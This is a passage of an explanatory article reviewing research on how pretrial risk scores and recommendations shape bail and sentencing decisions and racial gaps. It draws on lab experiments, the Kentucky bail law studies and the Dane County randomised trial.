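| Perceived risk, white defendants | 38.4% | 35.7% |
| Detention rate, Black defendants | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Detention rate, white defendants | 38.7% | 35.9% |

Perceived risk fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap in perceived risk grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points. The detention gap in the table grew from 9.0 to 9.6 points. Green and Chen also report an overall gap that grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. These figures may differ from the table's because they weighted every decision equally instead of every defendant.

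They then estimated how the chance of detention depended on perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% |

Participants who saw the score were more lenient when perceived risk was below about 42% and stricter when it was above. As in the invented example, the same difference in perceived risk led to a larger difference in detention when participants saw the score. An increase in perceived risk from 30% to 40% added 13.5 points to the chance of detention without the score and 18 points with it.

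### What the 1.9% measures

Green and Chen's main finding on race is that the change in the second stage increased the disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points. This comes from a simulation in which they fitted models of participants' predictions and decisions, then applied them to 4,375 other defendants. In one version, the score changed only the predictions. In the other, it also changed how people turned predictions into decisions.

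| | Score changes predictions only | Score changes both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in detention | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| False positive rate | 27.4% | 24.2% |

The change in the second stage lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points, or about a third. The false positive rate also fell.

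The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Green and Chen ran the simulation 1,000 times and report a p-value below 0.001, but more runs would lower the p-value without adding any evidence about how people behave. Their standardised effect size of 1.06 implies that results typically varied by about 1.8 points from run to run, nearly as much as the effect itself. Every run used the same fitted models, so this variation doesn't include the uncertainty from fitting them to only 300 defendants. When Green and Chen tested the models on defendants left out of the fitting, the predicted detention rates were off by an average of 5.9 points, although the errors roughly cancelled out.

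The models also allowed the score to change how race, age, charge and criminal record affected decisions at a given level of perceived risk. The 1.9 points therefore include the effects of any such changes, as well as the effect of the greater weight on risk.

### Did people really weigh risk differently?

Detention could become more closely tied to average perceived risk even if nobody changed the weight they gave to risk. Suppose 100 people would each detain anyone whose risk they put above 45%, and their average estimate for one defendant is 60%. Without a score, their estimates vary widely, and 70 of them would detain the defendant. With a score, their estimates cluster around 60%, and 85 would detain the defendant using the same 45% threshold. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30%, clustering would lower the detention rate.

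Scores may well make people's estimates of risk more uniform, since about 41% of the predictions made with advice in Green and Chen's first experiment exactly matched the score. More uniform estimates could widen the racial gap in detention even if people were no more concerned about risk.

Green and Chen also considered whether the score made people more confident in their estimates. They think this is unlikely, partly because participants who saw the score did not report more confidence than those who didn't. Participants who saw the score also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that people did not notice the change in their own behaviour, but the answers would also make sense if people had not changed how they weighed risk.

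The loan results were different. The score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but participants rejected about as many applicants with the score (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). Green and Chen infer that the score made people more averse to risk at every level. Clustering would not explain this result, but people making loan decisions may have paid less attention to the score than people making predictions, who earned a bonus for accuracy. If so, the averages would poorly reflect what the decision-makers believed.

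### Judges sentencing a poor or an affluent defendant

A score can also change professional judges' decisions unequally. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a hypothetical defendant convicted of a drug offence to probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly varied whether he was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information, which was the same for both defendants. The results below, from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, show the probability of a jail or prison sentence.

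| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poor defendant than the affluent one without risk information, and 16.8 points more likely with it, a swing of 30.5 points. If about 85 judges read each version, a rough 95% range for the swing is 10 to 51 points. The researchers had tentatively expected that the effect of risk information would not depend on the defendant's wealth, which is another reason to replicate the study.

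Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to risk, so that poverty began to count against the defendant. Judges may also have read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor. The study did not measure perceived risk, so it can't show whether judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave it.

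Professional judges can respond differently to identical risk information depending on who the defendant is, and this finding carries over to bail. The disparity without a risk score is therefore a poor guide to the disparity with one. The size and direction of the effect do not carry over to race, because the study did not vary the defendant's race, and race may not affect judgements of blame and risk in the way that poverty does. Blame is also less relevant in a bail hearing, since the court has not yet found the defendant guilty. The researchers warn that the experiment may overestimate the effect, because they deliberately chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence.

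### Court staff and the defendant's race

Two experiments with court professionals varied the defendant's race. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts a description of a Black or white person with a low or high risk level. Participants were more likely to recommend release with conditions, rather than without them, when the risk was high, but only if the person was white. This could mean that a low score helps Black defendants less than white defendants. The result doesn't fit the idea that risk information always counts for more when the defendant is Black. The study compared risk levels and ways of presenting them, so it doesn't show what participants would have recommended without a score.

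McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, measured both stages, prediction and decision, in the same people. They asked 309 juvenile court professionals, mostly probation officers, about a 15-year-old boy labeled low, moderate, high or very high risk. Participants estimated his chance of committing another crime within a year. After learning that he had tested positive for marijuana, they said how likely they would be to order or recommend placing him in a facility.

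Participants interpreted the same label very differently. Their risk estimates for the low-risk boy averaged 17% but went as high as 50%. Each 10-point increase in estimated risk was associated with an increase of about 2 points in the stated likelihood of placement. The boy's race did not significantly change how participants responded to the label, but the researchers did not test whether the same estimate carried more weight for a Black boy. They also excluded 221 people who failed questions about basic facts of the case. People who had read about a Black boy were more likely to get his race wrong, so the exclusions could have distorted the racial comparison.

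### Consequences and hearings

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment earned $3 whatever they chose, and their choices, unlike a judge's, could not send anyone to jail. A judge may also fear blame for a mistake made against a tool's advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra personal penalty. The lack of consequences in the experiment is a good reason not to apply the 1.9-point estimate to real courts, but it does not show whether the effect on judges would be larger or smaller.

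Legal training doesn't necessarily make participants a good substitute for judges either. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, gave the same case materials to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. Sympathy strongly affected the judges' decisions but the law did not, while the students showed the opposite pattern. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that experimental results are likely to apply to real courts only if the experiments are fairly realistic and, in particular, use real judges. Their evidence that laypeople and judges behave differently comes mainly from specifically legal tasks, so it may be less relevant to how people weigh risk against liberty. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as laypeople.

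The lack of a hearing may be a more serious problem for a study of how people balance risk against liberty. Green and Chen's profiles contained race, gender and the five facts that the tool used to predict misconduct. They did not mention whether the defendant had a job to lose or children to look after. Participants therefore knew a lot about each defendant's risk but almost nothing about how jail would harm that person, which a defence lawyer can raise at a hearing. The judges in the sentencing experiment had more detailed case files, but they never met the defendant or heard from a lawyer. Skeem and colleagues expect both wealth and risk information to have weaker effects in a real courtroom, where judges have more material and deal with the people involved.

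## Racial gaps after courts adopted risk scores

Experiments can show how people react to a risk score, but not how racial gaps change when a whole court system starts using one. Some of the best evidence on those changes comes from Kentucky, where House Bill 463 required judges, starting in June 2011, to consider a risk score that had been optional. The law also recommended release without money bail for most defendants.

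### Bail decisions by phone

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the state's judges set bail. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviewed the defendant in jail and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard about the charges and the incident and decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Officers did not state the defendant's race in the eight sample calls Albright listened to, but names can suggest race, and the judges' forms listed it at the time.

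The officer computed the score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, and a missed court date and a prior misdemeanour conviction each added 2. Unlike the PSA, which replaced it in 2013, this tool included questions about housing and income. The 22-year-old theft defendant from Dane County would have scored 11 if his charge had been in Kentucky's lowest class of felony. If he also had no verified local address (2 points) and no verified means of support (1 point), he would have scored 14.

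Those three points could have moved a defendant to a different risk level. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard only the level. The new law recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk and made no recommendation for high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. The recommendation was therefore far more lenient than judges had been. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14.

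### Many fewer bail orders, few extra releases

The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy organisation. The economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also found that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits.

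The law had a much larger effect on bail orders. Albright estimates that it raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by about 16 percentage points, from 31%. The two results come from different samples and methods, but both can be true because many defendants would have paid their bail anyway.

Suppose that before the law, 31 of every 100 such defendants leave jail without money bail and another 32 pay to leave, so 63 are free. After the law, judges release 16 more people without money bail. If 12 of those 16 would otherwise have paid to leave, they keep their money, but only four more people get out, which brings the total to 67.

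The racial gap in bail orders can therefore change by a different amount than the racial gap in release. For example, if Black defendants were less able to pay bail than other defendants, not requiring money bail would be more likely to change whether they were released.

### How uneven uptake widens a statewide gap

According to Albright's (2024) summary in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient about release after the law. This difference between judges can widen a statewide racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

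In a hypothetical state, counties A and B both release 60% of defendants of each race. After the state adopts a risk score, county A releases 70% of each race and county B still releases 60%.

| | County A | County B | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Additional white defendants released | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Additional Black defendants released | 10 | 0 | 10 |
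| White release rate after the change | 70% | 60% | 66.4% |
| Black release rate after the change | 70% | 60% | 61.7% |

The release rate rises by 6.4 percentage points for white defendants and 1.7 for Black defendants, creating a 4.8-point gap in a state that had none. Neither county has a gap between its white and Black release rates. The statewide gap arises because 64% of the state's white defendants are in the county that became more lenient, compared with 17% of its Black defendants.

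Uneven uptake can also favour Black defendants. If county B's release rate had risen by 10 percentage points and county A's had not changed, the statewide rate would have risen by 8.3 points for Black defendants and 3.6 for white defendants. A new policy's effect on a statewide gap therefore depends partly on which courts respond to it.

When Stevenson allowed each circuit court to have its own change over time, she no longer found a change in racial disparities. This means she found no change in how the same court treated Black and white defendants relative to each other. The law could still have changed the statewide racial gap. In the invented state, the same analysis would also find no change, although the statewide gap grew from zero to 4.8 points.

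The relevant result depends on the question. A judge in county B could fairly say that the court treats everyone alike. But a legislature that adopted the score for the whole state would still have to explain why the score mostly helped white defendants.

### The effect of the recommendation itself

Courts often introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to know which one changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, a law added the recommendation in June 2011, but judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before then, and the formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from that period to estimate the effect of the recommendation separately. She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change could have altered the mix of cases.

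The increase of about 16 points comes from comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. But they also had a milder risk label and were less likely to have a felony conviction.

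Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap at the line was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Of the people just above the line, 16% avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

However, the law also required judges to hear the risk level, so part of the 6.2 points could come from the label itself if some judges had not asked about it before. Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had heard the label before the law. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that line, so only the label could explain a change there. The effect of a low label was 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 before it. If the label had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, judges had been hearing it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

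Adjusting for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40%. The 50% figure in *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, comes from an earlier version of the study.

The estimates depend on less than three months of decisions from before the law, so they are less certain than the size of the data set suggests. But they are consistent with a separate test, in which Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. A judge could easily see without a score that someone with a minor charge and no record was low risk, yet the share of these defendants released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

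Other research also suggests that recommendations matter in themselves. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which officials sometimes miscalculated recommendations, making them too high or too low. These errors still affected sentences, although they carried no information about the offender.

### Less blame for a lenient decision

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person is arrested again, the decision looks like a mistake, but if the judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether jail was necessary. After the law, a judge could say that the legislature had recommended release, so, as Albright says in McKay's article, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

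In her model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. The judge's expected blame is then 2 units. If money bail brings a 50% chance of jail, and jailing someone carries a penalty of 3 units for the judge, the expected penalty is 1.5 units, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation cuts the blame to 7 units, the expected blame falls to 1.4 units, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

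Most Kentucky judges already knew the defendant's risk level, so the recommendation should have changed little if it only gave them information about risk. The increase in lenient decisions is good evidence that it also affected them in some other way. The increase is weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. Judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's data do not measure blame, and all three explanations predict more leniency for the same defendants.

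If this explanation is right, recommending detention also carries a danger, because judges could face extra blame for releasing someone against that advice. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

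The 2024 version of Albright's study also compares the law's effects by race. The ranges below are calculated from its standard errors.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Estimated increase after the law | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the increase | 13 to 22 points | 2 to 17 points |

Both groups benefited, but white defendants gained almost twice as much. In a model that included everyone, the racial difference in the effect was 8 points, with an approximate 95% range of 1 to 15, so the direction of the difference is fairly well supported but its size is uncertain.

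The difference also appeared among defendants with the same score. Before the law, judges released Black and white defendants without money bail at similar rates at most scores, and released Black defendants this way slightly more often at a few. Afterwards, they released white defendants without money bail consistently more often at the scores that brought a recommendation of leniency. At higher scores, where there was no recommendation, the two groups' rates stayed similar.

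If judges had followed every recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. Their scores were higher mainly because of missed court dates and felony and violent convictions. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges departing from this rule rather than from the difference in risk levels.

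The April 2025 version contains no results by race, though it does not withdraw the earlier ones. Those findings therefore deserve less confidence than the main result, which Albright has kept and refined. Her adjustment for judges who had not previously heard the risk level also does not cover the racial estimates, so the 17.5 and 9.4 points may include some effect of the newly mandatory score as well as the effect of the recommendation.

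### Different judges or different treatment

The racial difference could have arisen because individual judges followed the recommendation more often for white defendants, or because the judges who followed it most saw few Black defendants. Albright separated these explanations by allowing each judge's overall response to the law to differ, which in effect compares Black and white defendants who came before the same judge. The difference shrank from 8 points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant.

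Most of the difference arose because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. For every additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. By that estimate, a judge whose defendants were 30% Black increased lenient decisions by about 10 points less than a judge whose defendants were 5% Black.

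In an earlier and better-known account, The Intercept (2020) reported on a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the news site that judges treated moderate risk as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants, which would be a disparate interaction like those in the laboratory experiments. But Albright's later analysis suggests that much of this pattern could have arisen even if each judge treated moderate scores the same way regardless of race, as long as stricter judges worked where more defendants were Black.

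The same judge could still have treated Black and white defendants differently, because the data are not precise enough to tell whether the remaining 2-point gap is real. Race could also have influenced the judges' choices that made uptake uneven. For example, a judge in a racially mixed county might be stricter with everyone because local voters associate crime with Black residents.

Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright similarly suggests that those in racially mixed counties may feel that a recommendation protects them less from public criticism. In the example above, if the recommendation cut a judge's blame only from 10 units to 8, the left side would be 1.6, still above 1.5, and the judge would keep setting money bail. Two defendants with the same risk and the same recommendation would then get different decisions because they were arrested in different counties.

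The link between a judge's response and the share of defendants who were Black remained when Albright controlled for other facts about the judges and their counties, including crime rates, contested elections and each judge's race, gender and experience. But the link was no longer statistically significant when she controlled for whether the county was rural (fewer than 50,000 people). The pattern may therefore partly reflect a difference between rural and urban courts that is unrelated to how voters in mixed counties react.

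Under either explanation, training judges to read a score the same way for Black and white defendants would do little to reduce a gap that arises because some courts follow the recommendation less than others. A state would need to find out why those courts follow it less, and whether they have good reasons.

### Are judges right to override?

A judge may have good reason to override a score, such as knowing something that the tool does not take into account. The Bail Project's manager in Kentucky told The Intercept that homeless clients without an address, whom the state's tool scored as riskier, returned to court when the organisation helped them. If judges override mostly because they know such things, pressing them to follow the score more closely could lead to worse decisions.

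*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Judges there responded to the tool, and release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But judges also often overrode its recommendations, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

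Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A lenient judge releases more people and so will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge predicts risk well. Simply comparing misconduct after overrides with misconduct after other decisions would therefore be unfair to judges.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. Judges detained some of these people, so the researchers estimate the misconduct rate for all 80 by extending the trend across judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. If the estimate is 17%, the judge's choices led to a misconduct rate 3 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Leniency cannot explain the difference, because both release the same number of defendants.

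A judge who departs from the tool only because he or she prefers to release more or fewer people would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure. Any difference comes from ranking defendants' risk differently than the tool does.

On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The study's 2025 journal version also reports that about 90% did worse than the algorithm.

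These figures depend on the assumption that preventing misconduct is the judge's only legitimate aim at a given release rate. The law in that city supports this assumption, since it lets judges consider facts about a case only if they are relevant to misconduct. But a judge who took a slightly larger risk to keep a parent out of jail would count as less skilled. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of misconduct, including one that gave more weight to more harmful kinds. These alternative definitions help account for judges who care more about violence than about missed court dates, but they don't account for concern about a defendant's family.

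### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates for people with similar scores and recorded facts, so a court could not tell them apart by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the tool lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that unrecorded information helped them. The other judges did worse than the algorithm's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered made their decisions less accurate.

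The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the more accurate judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment or mental health counselling. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic cases, becoming much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

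Race came up most directly in a survey that asked the judges what they considered when deciding whether to impose money bail. The less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This suggests that some judges bring race into decisions when they override a score that does not use it. But the answers do not show whether the less accurate judges were harsher to Black defendants, and people may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

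Angelova and colleagues found similar effects on accuracy within racial groups. They also report that the best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both fairness and accuracy. Human discretion therefore need not worsen a tool's racial disparities, although most judges in this city lacked the skill to improve on its predictions.

Similar accuracy results for each race do not show how overrides affected the release gap. Suppose a judge detains five low-risk Black defendants and releases five riskier Black defendants in their place, then does the same with white defendants. Misconduct rises, but the release gap stays the same. If the judge instead detains five low-risk Black defendants and releases five riskier white defendants, both misconduct and the gap increase.

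### Departures from the score at sentencing

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how Virginia judges used risk scores when sentencing convicted defendants. Albright notes that both their study and hers suggest judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. She also cites their work as evidence that judges may respond to a score differently depending on a defendant's age.

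A departure from the score is harder to interpret at sentencing than at a bail hearing. A 20-year-old may be more likely than a 40-year-old to reoffend, but a judge may also think a young person deserves less punishment. A judge who ignores a young defendant's high score may therefore not have misjudged the risk. This leniency can still affect racial gaps if white and Black defendants benefit from it at different rates.

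## Randomised trials of risk scores in court

Kentucky adopted its recommendation for the whole state at once, so researchers had to estimate its effect from changes over time, which other events could also have influenced. In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases come with a risk score. The cases with and without a score are then alike on average, so researchers can compare the decisions directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first to test an algorithmic risk score with real judges.

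### How the Dane County trial worked

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not choose a case's number. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the commissioner a printout with the defendant's PSA scores, the county's recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. In odd-numbered cases, the commissioner decided without the printout. The lawyers at the hearing could also see the printout, so the trial measured the effect of giving it to both them and the commissioner.

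The county tried a risk tool partly because it was concerned about racial disparities, so the researchers measured racial fairness as well as missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail.

### Small changes in bail, no detectable change in outcomes

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows decisions for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

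| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The printout reduced the share of signature bonds at this score by 13 percentage points, and low cash bail mostly replaced them. Decisions tended to be more lenient with the printout for defendants with low scores, so the changes largely cancelled out. In the first year's data, 74.8% of decisions overall were signature bonds without the printout and 74.4% with it.

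The printout had no significant effect on any of the outcomes, including missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness. In cases with the printout, 28% of defendants had a new arrest, compared with 27% in cases without it.

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses at an explanation. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Selective labels could explain some of why the difference was small, if the riskiest people with high scores never left jail.

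The second explanation is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% would commit misconduct with a signature bond but not with, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way with either. If the printout moved 13 of every 100 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail, and 5% of those 13 responded, misconduct would fall by less than one case per 100 defendants, which would be very hard to detect.

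Other features of the county could also have weakened the effect. Some defendants paid their cash bail and went free, so a move to low cash bail did not always mean jail. Circuit judges could later review bail, but few of them looked at the printout, according to Greiner and colleagues. The same commissioner also decided cases with and without the printout. Participants in Green and Chen's follow-up experiment seemed to learn from the scores they saw. If the commissioner did too, the printout may have influenced decisions even in cases that lacked one, which would make its measured effect too small.

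### Which racial differences the trial could detect

In the first-year analysis, Greiner and colleagues measured racial disparities using false positive rates, false negative rates, overall error rates, and comparisons of average outcomes by race at different levels of the risk factors. Danser and colleagues' summary does not list the measures of racial disparity.

The researchers based the error rates on the PSA score, not on the commissioner's decision. For example, they treated every new-arrest score of 4 or more as a prediction of a new arrest, then compared the false positive rates in cases with and without the printout, separately for Black and white defendants. They repeated this with other cut-offs.

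This measure depends little on how the commissioner treated people. Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants who commit no misconduct have scores of 4 or more. The false positive rate is 40% whether the commissioner gives all of those 40 people cash bail or none of them, as long as they still commit no misconduct. The printout could change the rate only by changing misconduct, which it hardly did. Finding no racial effect on these measures is therefore weak evidence that the printout left racial differences in bail unchanged.

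Greiner and colleagues found one significant result when they compared false positives by race. With a cut-off of 3 on the new-arrest scale, white defendants had a higher false positive rate when the printout was available. The researchers gave this result little weight because it was one of many comparisons and did not appear at other cut-offs.

Imai and colleagues' counts for 1,891 first arrests in the same year allow a more direct test. The table shows the share of defendants who got a signature bond and the release gap between white and non-white defendants.

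| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 79% | 92% |
| White women | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men | 71% | 70% |
| White men | 76% | 73% |
| Release gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |

The gap narrowed by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range, calculated from the counts, runs from a narrowing of 10.5 points to a widening of 5. The first-year data therefore can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction, although a widening as large as Kentucky's 8 points falls outside the range. If cases kept arriving at the same rate for the full 30 months, the final data could still be too limited to detect a change of about 5 points.

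The increase for non-white women is striking, but it comes from only 154 people and is one of four comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

The trial's other estimates were also imprecise at first. With 2,262 arrests from the first year, Greiner and colleagues could not rule out an increase or decrease of 3.5 percentage points in missed court dates. Time in jail averaged 54 days, and the printout's effect on it could have been anything from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more. The final data should give narrower ranges, but Danser and colleagues' summary does not report them.

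### Comparing the commissioner's errors with and without the PSA

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the 1,891 first arrests to compare the commissioner's errors directly. It counted cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would have avoided misconduct with a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the defendant committed misconduct. By this definition, a defendant who paid cash bail and was released could still be a false positive.

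Nobody can count the false positives because of selective labels, but randomisation lets researchers calculate how the printout changed their number. The table converts Imai and colleagues' first-year counts into cases per 1,000.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

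Let K be the number of people per 1,000 who would avoid a new arrest if everyone got a signature bond. Cases were randomly assigned, so K is the same on average with and without the printout. Without the printout, 524 of these people got signature bonds, so the other K − 524, who got cash bail, were false positives. With the printout, there were K − 531 false positives.

The printout therefore reduced false positives by 7 per 1,000 whatever K is, for example from 76 to 69 if K is 600, or from 176 to 169 if K is 700. False negatives fell from 224 to 213, so total errors fell by 18 per 1,000. These estimates assume that the printout affected defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision, and that the printout in one case did not influence decisions in others.

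A decrease of 18 errors per 1,000 is much too small to distinguish from chance. A rough 95% range, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 90 fewer errors per 1,000 to 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, which can make the estimates more precise, and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no significant improvement when they estimated the effects separately for white and non-white defendants.

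When the commissioner saw the recommendation, agreement with it rose from 70% to 76%. The increase was clearest among white defendants and men. In Kentucky, the effect was also larger for white defendants, but the recommendation there could only encourage leniency. In Dane County, greater agreement could mean either more signature bonds or more cash bail.

### What would happen if the recommendation decided

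The recommendation did not automatically set bail for any group in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how that policy would perform. In Dane County, the recommendation was stricter than the commissioner for roughly 200 people in every 1,000 hearings and more lenient for roughly 90.

The commissioner gave the 200 people signature bonds, so researchers know whether they were arrested again. If 60 were, following the recommendation would have removed 60 false negatives and added 140 false positives, a net increase of 80 errors. The recommendation favoured signature bonds for the 90 people, but they got cash bail, so nobody knows whether they would have been arrested again with signature bonds. Giving them signature bonds could have removed up to 90 errors or added up to 90.

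The total effect is therefore between 10 fewer errors and 170 more, so it is unclear which policy is better. But following the recommendation would have increased false positives by at least 50, because it would have added 140 and removed only 90 even if all 90 people would have stayed out of trouble.

New violent arrests are much rarer. If only 10 of the 200 people had one, following the recommendation would have added 190 false positives and removed 10 false negatives. Total errors would have risen by at least 90, whatever the 90 people would have done.

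The recommendation would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner alone for all three kinds of misconduct. For new violent arrests, it would also have produced significantly more errors in total.

The increase in false positives was especially large for non-white defendants. Total errors for this group also rose significantly for new arrests and new violent arrests. Among white defendants, the increase in false positives was not significant for missed court dates or new arrests. Replacing the commissioner's decisions with the recommendations could therefore have placed most of the extra, unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants. But a significant result in only one group does not prove that the effects differ between groups, and Ben-Michael and colleagues do not report a direct test of this.

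Some people might accept more unnecessary cash bail to prevent misconduct. For missed court dates, the commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the recommendation if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent arrests, they were clearly better if the order is at least 0.35 times as bad as such an arrest. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better.

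These results concern the county's recommendation. A more lenient local table could reduce false positives without any change to the PSA scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a large language model, to choose between cash bail and release using the facts the PSA uses. Its choices would have produced more false positives than the commissioner's, overall and for both white and non-white defendants, without clearly reducing false negatives. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is little evidence of how they would perform.

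### People who would respond alike to bail

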